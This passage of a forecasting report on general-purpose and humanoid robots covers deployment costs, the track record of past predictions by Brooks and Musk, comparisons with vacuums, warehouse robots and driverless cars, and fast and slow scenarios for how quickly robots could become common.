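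Speed can also improve quickly. In November 2025 the Chinese company 星动纪元 (Robotera) began installing parcel-handling robots at a postal centre in Shenzhen. The robots had handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests, but at first they handled only about 100 at the centre, where the light was dim and the parcels were more varied. By March they handled about 900, and by the end of May about 1,200, as many as a skilled worker. If all else stayed the same, a twelvefold increase in speed would cut the cost of handling each parcel by more than 90%, which no plausible cut in the robots' price could achieve in six months.

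### Why a cheap robot can still be expensive to use

The robots in Shenzhen needed engineers, who adjusted the machines and trained the model by day, then stayed at night to restart robots that had stopped. 越十三 notes that nobody has counted the cost of their time. That cost would be small if the company could reuse the work at hundreds of other centres. By the end of May, the company had installed more than 100 robots at more than ten centres. But a small business with an unusual job may have to pay for all the adjustments itself.

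This is why the $20,000 robot in the table still costs $29 per worker-hour of output. Its price is 90% lower, but deployment, upkeep and supervision cost the same, so the total falls by only about 40%. A simpler robot might also cost less to maintain, although it might wear out sooner. If it needs a barrier to keep people away, the buyer must also pay for the barrier and the floor space.

The AI can be a large running cost too. Playground estimates that if progress since September continues, within a year a language model could complete most of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's physical robots for about $12 per task, down from about $115. At $30.50 an hour, $12 pays for about 24 minutes of a worker's time. Language models would still be too expensive for short, repetitive jobs unless they wrote a program or handed the work to a cheaper policy.

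The cheapest humanoids are also hard for some of the best-paying customers to buy. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. However, *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) reports that an American regulator has put Chinese robots on its import ban list. In China, factory labour costs only $4 to $6 an hour, according to a summary of Roland Berger's study on Live in the Future. Even a $20,000 robot that worked as fast as a person would cost about $14 an hour in the example above, so it would need much cheaper upkeep to compete with Chinese workers.

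American makers may have little room to cut prices. The materials for Agility's previous Digit robot cost $125,000, which, as Black points out, is more than a customer pays in a year for the new one. Three years' rent would cover the materials, but Agility also has to pay for research, repairs and staff. In 2025 it had sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140.2 million. Parts should cost less as Agility makes more robots, and it has orders for 1,000 and a factory designed to make 10,000 a year.

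### Households as buyers

Anthropic's 0.3% figure covers only paid work, so it can't show whether a robot would be worth buying for unpaid housework. Few families would be replacing a paid worker, so most would compare the robot's price with the value of their own free time, as they do with a dishwasher.

Suppose a home robot costs $20,000, lasts five years, needs $1,000 a year in upkeep and does chores that would take a person 10 hours a week:

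(20,000 + 5 × 1,000) ÷ (10 × 52 × 5) ≈ $10 per hour saved

Many people would pay that, even though the robot is idle most of the time. Speed matters much less than in a warehouse, because a robot that takes all night to tidy a kitchen costs its owner nothing extra. But upkeep has to cost far less than an industrial robot's. At Digit's $36,000 a year, each hour saved would cost about $77.

Supervision is the other big difference between workplaces and homes. An employer can pay one person to look after ten robots, but a family has only one, and someone who has to watch it work saves no time. Home humanoids already sell for around $20,000 to $30,000, close to Rivière and Denain's threshold for a large consumer market, so reliability is now a bigger obstacle than price.

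## How accurate were past forecasts, and how long did similar machines take?

Most forecasts that gave a date for household or general-purpose robots were too early, some by decades. Lists of these failures make forecasters look worse than they are, because no forecast can prove right until the robots arrive. The histories of similar machines are a better guide. Industrial arms, robot vacuums and warehouse robots took roughly 10 to 20 years to go from a convincing demonstration to common use, and driverless cars still aren't common after about 20. At the same pace, counting from 2025, general-purpose robots would become common around 2035 to 2045, or later, but four cases are weak evidence for any range.

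### "Always about a decade away"

In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told *Time* magazine that "the real market for personal robots is ten years away". In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote both in their December 2026 work on Claude's behaviour in robots. Their plot, titled "Robotics is always about a decade away", shows published predictions from researchers, industry, governments, the press and analysts against the year they were made.

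Forecasts that always put general-purpose robots ten years away tell you almost nothing about when the robots will come, because the predicted date moves a year later every year. If the robots become common in 2040, forecasters with good evidence about that date would have said "57 years" in 1983, "35 years" in 2005 and "14 years" in 2026.

The verdict on each quoted forecast also depends on its wording. The Roomba went on sale in 2002, so the analyst was about a decade too early if a robot vacuum counts as a personal robot. If the term covers only machines that do general chores, the forecast still has not come true 43 years after it was made. The Korean forecast failed on any reading because it covered every household.

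### Why lists of failed forecasts mislead

If something hasn't happened yet, every forecast of it whose date has passed is wrong, however good the forecasters were. Imagine that in 1985 a hundred roboticists each named a different year for the arrival of general-purpose robots, from 1986 to 2085. By the end of 2025, 40 of those forecasts would have failed. But if the robots then arrived in 2035, the group's median forecast would be almost exactly right.

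Bhamidipaty and colleagues fade the dots for predictions that aren't due yet. This helps a reader see the problem but doesn't remove it, because the dark dots, which mark predictions already due, could only have been failures.

A second bias comes from which forecasts get published and remembered. A journalist is more likely to print "ten years away" than "not in my lifetime", and people enjoy repeating confident predictions that failed. Many public forecasters are also raising money. People tend to forget accurate forecasts of narrower machines, because once a robot vacuum is an ordinary appliance, few think of it as a robot prediction that came true.

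This list shows that predictions of imminent household robots have been common for over 40 years, and that a new one needs better support than an impressive prototype. It can't show what share of forecasters were wrong. For a fairer test, someone has to publish a full set of predictions in advance and keep scoring them.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has done this since 1 January 2018, when he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight. He promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The main ones that bear on robots, with his assessments from Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and from his mid-2026 update, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, are:

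| What Brooks predicted | No earlier than | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo seemed to offer this by the start of 2025, but with human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Won't happen before 2028 |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | 2026 for a laboratory demonstration | No demonstration yet |
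| A robot that takes a package from a van into a house | 2025 for a demonstration, 2028 for use | No plausible demonstration yet |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Nothing that works repeatedly, even for one kind of help |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. In his mid-2026 update, he settled seven more early, leaving 19 open.

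Brooks's record is good, but the format of his predictions makes it look better than it is. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens sooner than he said. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a perfect score so far. The scorecard therefore tests whether Brooks was too pessimistic, and is weak evidence of how well he can predict the year something will arrive.

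Brooks also scores his own predictions, which matters most for driverless taxis. He wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels" like the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count it as a miss, because the cars get help from remote staff. He has a reasonable case. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Still, a passenger who pays for a ride with nobody in the front seat would probably say that driverless taxis have arrived.

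Brooks may also have been too hasty in dismissing the 50 cities. He reasoned that Waymo would reach ten major cities in 2026 and would then have to grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo was already in 14 cities by 2 September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). By late October it was in 15, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold rather than fivefold, which is still unlikely in a single year.

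The car industry did far worse. Brooks has tracked 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he finds that none of them came true, even late. He chose the predictions and uses a strict definition of self-driving, so a more lenient judge might count one or two as correct. Still, an outsider who assumed in 2017 that everything would take much longer than the executives promised would have been more accurate than nearly all of them.

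### Tesla's Optimus targets

Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has had a new target almost every year. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* lists two for 2023: that the robot would be ready for production, and that thousands would be in factories by the end of the year. Tesla missed both. The later targets, most of which came from its chief executive, Elon Musk, were:

| Date | Target | What happened |
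|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Robots at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Musk moved both dates back a year in July |
| July 2024 | Useful robots in low production for Tesla in 2025 and, "hopefully", high production for others in 2026 | No material use in the factories by January 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025, with several thousand doing useful things | A few hundred built by August |
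| Early 2026 | Public debut of the third version by the end of March | Musk moved it to the middle of the year |

The first two rows come from Morris (2024), writing in Fortune. Sources differ on the production target for 2025. Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025) gives 5,000, while the news site Electrek quotes Musk's figure of roughly 10,000. Tesla fell far short of either target, since even Counterpoint's estimate of nearly 800 Tesla robots for the year would be about 16% of the lower one.

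In January 2026 Musk said that Optimus was still in research and development and was "not in usage in our factories in a material way". Electrek (2026) summarises this as the robots doing no useful work, which is slightly harsher than what Musk said, since he added that they had done some basic tasks. The same month, he warned that production of Optimus and the Cybercab would start out "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

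Tesla's date for selling Optimus to other companies shows the pattern most clearly. The date was 2025 in April 2024, 2026 three months later, and 2027 by April 2026. It had moved back two years in two years, so customers were no closer to getting a robot by Tesla's own schedule.

Musk's record on driverless taxis is similar. In 2019 he promised a million of them by 2020. Tesla began a trial in Austin in June 2025 with around a dozen cars, according to Verdict, and Brooks notes that each had a Tesla employee in the front seat. In October Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year. By November the plan was to double the fleet to about 60.

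Musk probably would not have chosen these targets if he were betting on a date. Chief executives also use targets to motivate engineers and attract investors, and usually set them on the assumption that nothing will go wrong. Musk's targets are good evidence that buyers should heavily discount such targets, but weaker evidence of how badly a disinterested forecaster would have done.

### Forecasts that were too slow

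Some forecasts have been too pessimistic. Benjie Holson's estimate that home robots were at least 15 years away soon looked too high, as did Hans Peter Brøndmo's estimate of how many machines it would take to train them. Waymo began carrying paying passengers in San Francisco years before Brooks thought it could.

State of AI, an annual industry report, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because there was little evidence of useful deployment. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. The forecast was wrong about investment, but skepticism about useful deployment may still prove right.

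Physical machines can also spread faster than an expert expects. Brooks says he didn't foresee how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. The rocket launched 46 times in its first eight years and had reached a total of 582 launches eight years later. He puts that growth at 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. SpaceX had an unusual advantage because it was its own customer for about half of the launches.

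Most of the robotics forecasts that proved too slow were about early stages: whether a robot could do a task at all, how much data it would need, or when a service would open in one city. Those that proved too fast were mostly about common use or production in the thousands. There are too few examples to be sure of this pattern, but it would explain why Holson was too pessimistic and Musk too optimistic in the same years. A laboratory can get a new result within weeks once the model is good enough. Putting a robot in every home also requires factories, repairs, safety approval and millions of people deciding to buy one.

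### How long similar machines took

Past machines can give some idea of how long those later stages take, though past forecasts can't settle the question. A reference class is a set of cases similar enough to the present one to base a forecast on. The most obvious one for general-purpose robots is earlier robots that people eventually bought or rode in.

It is hard to choose a start date for measuring how long a machine took to reach common use. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to suit the robot. The date of a public event or first sale is safer. The end date is also a matter of judgement, so the dates for common use below are approximate.

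| Machine | Demonstration | Unfamiliar places | Paid work | Common use | Scale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | By 1961 | Skipped | 1961 | Early 1980s, after about 20 years | Over 4 million |
| Robot vacuum | Late 1990s | 2001–2002 | Sold to homes from 2001 | Around 2010, after about 13 years | 55 million cleaning robots from one maker |
| Mobile warehouse robot | About 2005 | Skipped | Mid-2000s | About 2015, after about 10 years | Over a million warehouse robots of all types at Amazon |
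| Driverless car | 2005 and 2007 | By about 2012, with a safety driver | 2020, with remote help | Not yet, after 19 to 21 years | About 4,500 Waymo cars |

**Industrial arms** began with the Unimate, which General Motors put to work in a New Jersey plant in 1961. It lifted hot metal parts out of a casting machine, a dangerous job for people. Factories had tens of thousands of arms by the early 1980s, and more than four million industrial robots now work worldwide, according to *Robots are questions as well as answers* (Mulgan, 2026).

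Like a general-purpose robot, the Unimate was meant to take over manual work, and buyers compared its cost with a worker's wages. But it couldn't see, and it repeated one movement in a spot that engineers had prepared for it. It spread slowly, both because factory owners were cautious and because the electronics of the time were limited. The first microprocessor appeared only in 1971. Robot makers today can already buy cheap computers, cameras and motors, but they face a much harder problem because their robots must work in homes that haven't been rebuilt to suit them.

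**Robot vacuums** are the only machines in the table that households bought in large numbers. Electrolux built a prototype in the late 1990s and began sales in 2001. iRobot released the Roomba a year later for about $200. Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, says the company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

The history of robot vacuums suggests that households will buy a robot quickly once it is cheap and does something useful. Robot vacuums had to work in unfamiliar homes from their first day on sale, but they could be useful while they were still bad at cleaning, because a vacuum that misses a corner will probably reach it the next day. They also never have to grasp objects. A robot that unloads a dishwasher has to do its job much better before people will trust it with a wine glass.

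Robot vacuums also didn't lead their makers to a robot that could do the other chores, even though selling millions of them provided experience with real homes. After more than 20 years of sales, even models that navigate a home very well can't deal with steps, as Brooks notes.

**Warehouse robots** spread fastest. Kiva Systems, founded in 2003, built low wheeled robots that carried whole shelves to human workers. Amazon bought the company for $775 million in 2012 and had tens of thousands of the robots a few years later. Workplaces could adopt general-purpose robots in a similar way, with one large customer calculating the savings and then ordering a whole fleet.

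Kiva's fast rollout is a poor guide to other robots because Amazon owned the robot maker, the warehouses and the work done in them. It could keep people out of the robots' area and design each new building around the robots. A robot for restaurants or care homes would need to win over thousands of separate owners, each with a different building. Ten years is therefore closer to the minimum than to the typical time for a machine that has to work in places that haven't been prepared for it.

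### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest comparison, because they too have to deal with strangers, clutter and rare events in places their makers don't control. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks traces them to 1987, when he heard a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's 132-mile desert race, a year after every entrant had failed within eight miles. Brooks says DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, held on closed streets with other traffic, made the cars seem practical to most people.

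He rode on a California highway in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Those eight years may be the most relevant figure for general-purpose robots, because household robots are now roughly where self-driving cars were in 2012, when they could drive on ordinary roads if someone was ready to take over.

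Growth was slow for years and then very fast. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026, according to Oh. A tenfold rise in 22 months means that the number doubled about every six and a half months:

22 ÷ log₂(10) ≈ 22 ÷ 3.32 ≈ 6.6 months

The forecasting site FutureSearch finds that Waymo's public figure for weekly rides then stayed at about half a million for eight months. Weekly driverless miles still rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. He also reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, more than half of Waymo's total.

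Waymo has about one vehicle for every 58,000 cars in the United States, based on the 4,488 vehicles covered by its November recall filings and Brooks's figure of about 260 million cars nationwide. The fleet grew 16% from June to November, a pace of about 43% a year. At that rate, it would take about 18 more years to reach 1% of American cars. A taxi serves more people than a private car, so driverless rides could become common well before then.

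### A car's failures and a robot's failures

A driverless car can kill someone, so each new fault can stop the whole fleet. In July 2026, Waymo told the American road-safety regulator that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In November, California barred Waymo from freeways, and within a week the company suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. FutureSearch now thinks Waymo is highly unlikely to reach its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

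A robot that folds towels has no such problem, so its maker can sell it at a reliability that would be unacceptable in a self-driving car. This is a good reason to expect some kinds of robot to reach paid work sooner than self-driving cars did, and a few already have.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more general, because a robot that can do any household chore will also handle knives, hot pans and medicine.

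Cars are also much simpler to control. Brooks counts three things that a car's software has to control (steering, engine power and braking), compared with around 80 joints in a humanoid. Roads have lanes, signs and laws, and a car mainly has to avoid touching anything, while a kitchen robot has to touch nearly everything it works on. Driving is one well-defined task, and it took more than a decade to get from the DARPA contests to paid service. Hundreds of loosely defined tasks seem unlikely to take less time, unless the AI is much better.

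The main reason to doubt the comparison is that AI is now much better. Waymo's engineers started without models already trained on internet data, and none of the machines in the table had software whose success rate doubled in two months, as GPT-6 Astra's did on physical robots. A reader asked Brooks whether generative AI might cut a 50-year process to about ten years. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about every earlier technology he had described.

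His answer is too quick, because better software can shorten the time a robot needs to learn a job, as it did for the parcel robots in Shenzhen. His point is stronger for what happens after the robot has learned the job. He argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware longer, because companies have to build supply chains and support customers. Robot vacuums and Amazon's warehouse robots spread faster, so 20 years isn't a fixed rule, but even with a better language model, companies still have to get robots certified as safe and build factories.

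### The range these cases imply

The three machines that became common took about 10, 13 and 20 years from a convincing demonstration. Driverless cars have taken at least 19 so far, so the range has no firm upper end. Physical Intelligence's robots tidied homes outside their training data in 2025, which is a fair starting point for general-purpose robots:

2025 + 10 to 20 years = 2035 to 2045, or later

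The forecast depends as much on the starting date as on the durations. In 2010 a PR2 could open doors and fetch beer from a refrigerator. Counting from then gives a range of 2020 to 2030, and the first half of that range has passed without general-purpose robots becoming common. The range would be later if the count began with a robot that can reliably clean an unfamiliar kitchen, because nobody has shown one yet.

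The table also leaves out machines that never became common. The shelved robots, such as ASIMO and Pepper, had convincing demonstrations too. Outside robotics, one market report forecast that flying taxis would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025, but Brooks finds that they earned nothing, and two of the leading companies went bankrupt. Because the table includes only successful machines, it is biased towards optimism, just as lists of failed forecasts are biased towards pessimism. The estimate of 10 to 20 years applies only if general-purpose robots succeed on roughly their present path.

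None of the four machines became common within ten years of its demonstration. A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a rough idea of how much that proves. If something has happened s times in n cases, the estimated chance that it happens in the next case is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) ≈ 17%

So if general-purpose robots were typical of this group, they would have about a one-in-six chance of becoming common before 2035. They aren't typical, because they have better AI and a much harder job, and it is unclear which difference matters more. The range is a reasonable starting point, but direct evidence about reliability, cost or safety could easily justify moving it by five years or more.

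Manufacturing could also add a delay even if the AI improved suddenly, because companies can copy software but have to build each robot. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that robots soon become able to do most manual work, and use other reference classes to estimate how quickly factories could then make them. Amazon needed more than a decade after buying Kiva to reach a million warehouse robots, even though it had the money, the buildings and a design that already worked.

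## What do current forecasts say, and why do they differ?

Current forecasts for general-purpose robots range from 2027 to after 2040, mostly because they predict different events. Forecasters expect impressive demonstrations in 2027, more industrial use by about 2028, and a reliable household robot between about 2030 and the mid-2030s. They disagree much more about how quickly such robots could then become common. Robots could spread quickly if AI greatly speeds up robotics research and robot production, or slowly if making them reliable, getting safety approval and installing them take years, as they did for earlier machines.

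### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have "a cool demo in 2027" but doesn't expect humanoids to be a common sight on streets for several more years, according to *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026). He was a little bolder in June 2025, when he said that 2027 might bring "robots that can do tasks in the real world", according to TechRadar.

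Gao Yang is chief scientist of Spirit AI, a Chinese company that develops robot models. AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), a Reuters interview, opens with the claim that humanoids could complete most general tasks from spoken instructions in 2027. Gao himself only expects that by mid-2027 a robot will respond with reasonable actions "to attempt the task", which it could do and still fail half the time. He calls entering homes "far harder" than industrial or service work. Spirit AI's robots succeed 90% of the time on simple tasks in living rooms arranged for them.

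Questions on forecasting platforms are about more precisely defined events, and most of the people who answer them don't sell robots. On Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions into one estimate, *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) asks when the public will be able to buy a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy. In November 2025 the estimate was July 2041, though from only 18 forecasters. Manifold, where people bet play money, has a question called *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, with a deadline of the start of 2030.

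Market projections estimate revenue rather than what robots will be able to do. Deloitte, a consultancy, cites one estimate that the humanoid industry will be worth $5 trillion by 2050. Its own projection for industrial robots is $21 billion in 2030. Even if humanoids earned that much in 2030, their revenue would have to grow by about 31% a year for 20 years to reach $5 trillion.

Some predictions have no date, so nobody can score them as wrong. For example, the founder of the Humanoids Summit, an industry event, told Fortune (2025) that "the question is really just how long it will take".

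The table sorts the dated forecasts by stage of arrival. It also includes *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario from November 2025, and forecasts by people whose arguments came up earlier.

| Stage | Who and when | Event | Year or chance | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Altman, October 2026 | OpenAI shows a humanoid | 2027 | OpenAI is building it |
| Demonstration | Gao, September 2026 | Robots make a reasonable attempt at spoken tasks | Mid-2027 | Develops robot models |
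| Paid work | Gao, September 2026 | First industrial uses, then simple service jobs | 2027–2028 | Develops robot models |
| Paid work | Agility representative, autumn 2025 | Digit works safely outside its enclosure | By autumn 2027 | Agility makes Digit |
| Paid work | *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, November 2025 | Household robots reach the level of Waymo's cars in 2025 | 2028–2030 | None known |
| Unfamiliar places, reliably | Manifold users, December 2025 | A reliable, general household robot exists | 49% before 2030 | None known |
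| Unfamiliar places, reliably | Metaculus, November 2025 | A reliable, general household robot exists | August 2032 (range 2029 to 2038) | None known |
| Unfamiliar places, reliably | Benjie Holson, 2026 | Home robots arrive | About 2032 at the earliest | Works in robotics |
| Low price only | Metaculus, July 2026 | A general-purpose robot that learns from video sells for under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 | None known |
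| On sale only | Metaculus, October 2025 | American consumers can buy Tesla's humanoid | May 2029 (range 2027 to 2033) | None known |
| Common use | Altman, October 2026 | Humanoids are a common sight on streets | Not for several years | OpenAI is building one |
| Common use | Metaculus, October 2025 | Total humanoids sold for household tasks | 3.47 million before 2031 | None known |
| Common use | Estimate cited by Deloitte | Humanoid industry worth $5 trillion | 2050 | Market projection |

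Rodney Brooks isn't in the table because he gives no date for the event he considers decisive, the invention of a safer way for robots to walk.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

Forecasts of the same event are fairly close. Manifold's 49% implies roughly even odds of a reliable household robot by about the start of 2030, and Metaculus's estimate is less than three years later. The Metaculus range alone spans nine years, so each forecaster's uncertainty matters more than the difference between the two platforms. Holson's date is a minimum, so it is compatible with a much later arrival.

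Small differences in the wording of questions can also make optimism seem to rise or fall. On Manifold, the chance of a reliable household robot before 2030 fell from 67% in January 2025, with five years left, to 49% in December. On Metaculus, the chance of a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 rose from about 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. These changes are compatible because a cheap robot doesn't have to be reliable. One reason Metaculus forecasters give for expecting a "yes" is that it's unclear what would count. Many robots already cost less than $20,000.

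The estimate of 3.47 million household humanoids before 2031 is harder to reconcile with the others. Makers will ship about 55,000 humanoids in 2026 if the fourth quarter matches the third. To reach the total, shipments would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 every year, with every robot going to a home:

55,000 × (1 + 2.5 + 2.5² + 2.5³ + 2.5⁴) ≈ 3.5 million

Millions of families would also have to buy a robot before the date when Metaculus forecasters expect a reliable household one. Only 23 people answered the sales question, and they may not be the people who forecast that date.

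### The fast case

People who expect a rapid change usually make an argument with four steps:

1. General AI models improve until they can do nearly all the work that people do at computers, including AI research.
2. These models can also operate robots, and they speed up robotics research.
3. A robot then earns back its price so quickly that investors pay for as many as factories can make.
4. Robots build more robots and factories, so production no longer depends on the number of human workers.

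AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, gives dates for the first step. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best humans at writing AI research code in March 2027 and at all AI research by August. By September it is making a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week, and in December it surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. The United States then uses it to industrialise rapidly and manufacture robots.

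These dates are earlier than the scenario's writers expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the group's median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) ranged from 2028 to 2035, and that the scenario is closer to what they considered the single most likely path.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes the clearest argument for the later steps. He argues that computer work already includes jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering, which require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so an AI that could do all such jobs could also operate machinery. He adds that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so hardware can do skilled work if something competent controls it.

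Binder estimated growth using US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from each other. Today the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots could do the work, the economy could reinvest far more. Binder calculates that physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. He expects robot production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI.

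Researchers at Forethought call this process the industrial explosion. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines make copies of themselves, and finally machines build products atom by atom. The paper also discusses the case for output eventually doubling every week. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in ten weeks, compared with ten years if output doubled yearly. Binder's slower rate has better support because it relies on production methods that factories already use, while nobody has built a machine that copies itself without human help.

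### Does better AI speed up robotics?

The second step is the least certain. AI can write robot software and run simulations quickly, but a physical test takes as long as the robot takes to move. If p is the share of research time that goes on physical tests, and AI makes everything else k times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ k)

With the 50-fold speed-up from AI 2027, the results are:

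| Share of time spent on physical tests | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14 times |
| 20% | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

These shares are invented, but they show why a huge acceleration in software research might produce a much smaller one in robotics. AI 2027 includes a similar limit. In its scenario, 300,000 AI researchers each think about 50 times as fast as a person, but progress speeds up only about 50-fold because experiments need computing power.

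Robotics researchers can reduce the delay by testing many robots at once or improving their simulations. But they can't yet rely on simulation alone. For example, the charger program that Claude developed using only simulation failed. Even so, a 4.6-fold speed-up would fit ten years of robotics research into about two.

The 2026 results give Binder's argument some support, since language models not built for robots rapidly got better at controlling them. But the models were still much better at understanding a task than at moving precisely, so AI might be able to do most office work long before it can assemble a machine.

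AGI forecasts also leave the arrival date of general-purpose robots uncertain. As of early 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was August 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. One of the question's conditions is that a robot assembles a model car, so the forecast already assumes some progress in robotics, but only enough for a demonstration.

### Would robots pay for themselves in weeks?

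Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour:

30,000 ÷ (30 × 24 × 7) ≈ 6 weeks

This is the robot's best case. Suppose instead that it works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, needs $36,000 of upkeep a year, as Digit does, and shares a supervisor with nine other robots:

yearly saving = 4,000 × 0.5 × $30 − $36,000 − 4,000 × $3 = $12,000

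The robot would then take two and a half years to pay for itself. AGI might remove the need for a supervisor and make the robot faster, so the calculation doesn't rule out the investment boom. It does show that the boom depends on AI that makes robots fast and independent, not just on cheap hardware. Short battery life also makes continuous work harder. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for at most two hours on a charge, though wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours.

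### How fast could factories make them?

For their production estimate, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, that is also when AI overtakes people at every cognitive task, but Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the factories.

By one estimate, a new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant is faster in the West. Ford converted its Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

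Parts are a tighter limit, especially reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is about nine times the likely output for 2026, and it assumes no other industry uses any of these parts. Robots with more complex hands might need three times as many reducers.

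Given all these limits, Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Wartime industry offers some support for such rapid growth, since American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with government money.

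The United States has about 130 million households. If factories made 3 million humanoids a year and all of them went to American homes, a tenth of households would have one after a little over four years. At 10 million a year, it would take about 16 months. Limited factory output therefore makes it very unlikely that robots will become common before 2030, but it wouldn't prevent this in the 2030s.

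### The slow case

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as factory building and regulation. The slow case depends mostly on the limits on automation, some of which are much weaker than others.

**Hardware supply** is the easiest constraint to overcome. Reducers need to be accurate to micrometres, but unlike computer chips, they can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a sudden rise in demand.

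Installation could also become faster. Engineers had to stay overnight with the first parcel robots in Shenzhen, but Claude can already connect to an unfamiliar robot in minutes. Binder calls a few years of delay a "rounding error", because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for his question, but a few years matter to someone who wants to know whether robots will be common in 2032 or 2037.

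**Reliability** is a bigger obstacle, especially with new objects and places. Rivière and Denain warn against assuming that a robot can handle them unless a test has shown it. Sudden progress could weaken this argument, though. For example, Generalist's failure rate fell sharply between GEN-0 and GEN-1. The Toyota Research Institute also compared a broadly trained model with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 physical and 47,000 simulated trials. After extra training for each task, the broadly trained model did at least as well as the single-task models on nearly all the tasks.

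**Safety approval** is probably the hardest to speed up for homes, because a household robot needs approval where the family lives. Binder argues that regulation can't stop automation, because places that allow it will become much richer than places that don't. That argument works for factories, which can move to another country and export their products. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that a robot's size and appearance can also affect regulation and public acceptance.

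The two cases are therefore partly about different robots. Binder's automated economy consists mostly of factory arms, self-driving excavators and machines on wheels, and he says its growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace babysitters. Industry could automate very quickly while homes still had no robot that could do chores.

### What would favour each side by the end of 2028?

OpenAI's planned demonstration will be weak evidence, because both sides already expect impressive demonstrations. Tests of the disputed steps would be more informative:

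| What to watch | Would favour a fast arrival | Would favour a slow arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Whether better AI carries over to robots | Success on precise physical tasks rises with each new general model | Models improve greatly at office work, but little with physical robots |
| Whole chores in unfamiliar homes, where Figure reported 56% | Over 90% in homes that outsiders choose | Still below about 75% |
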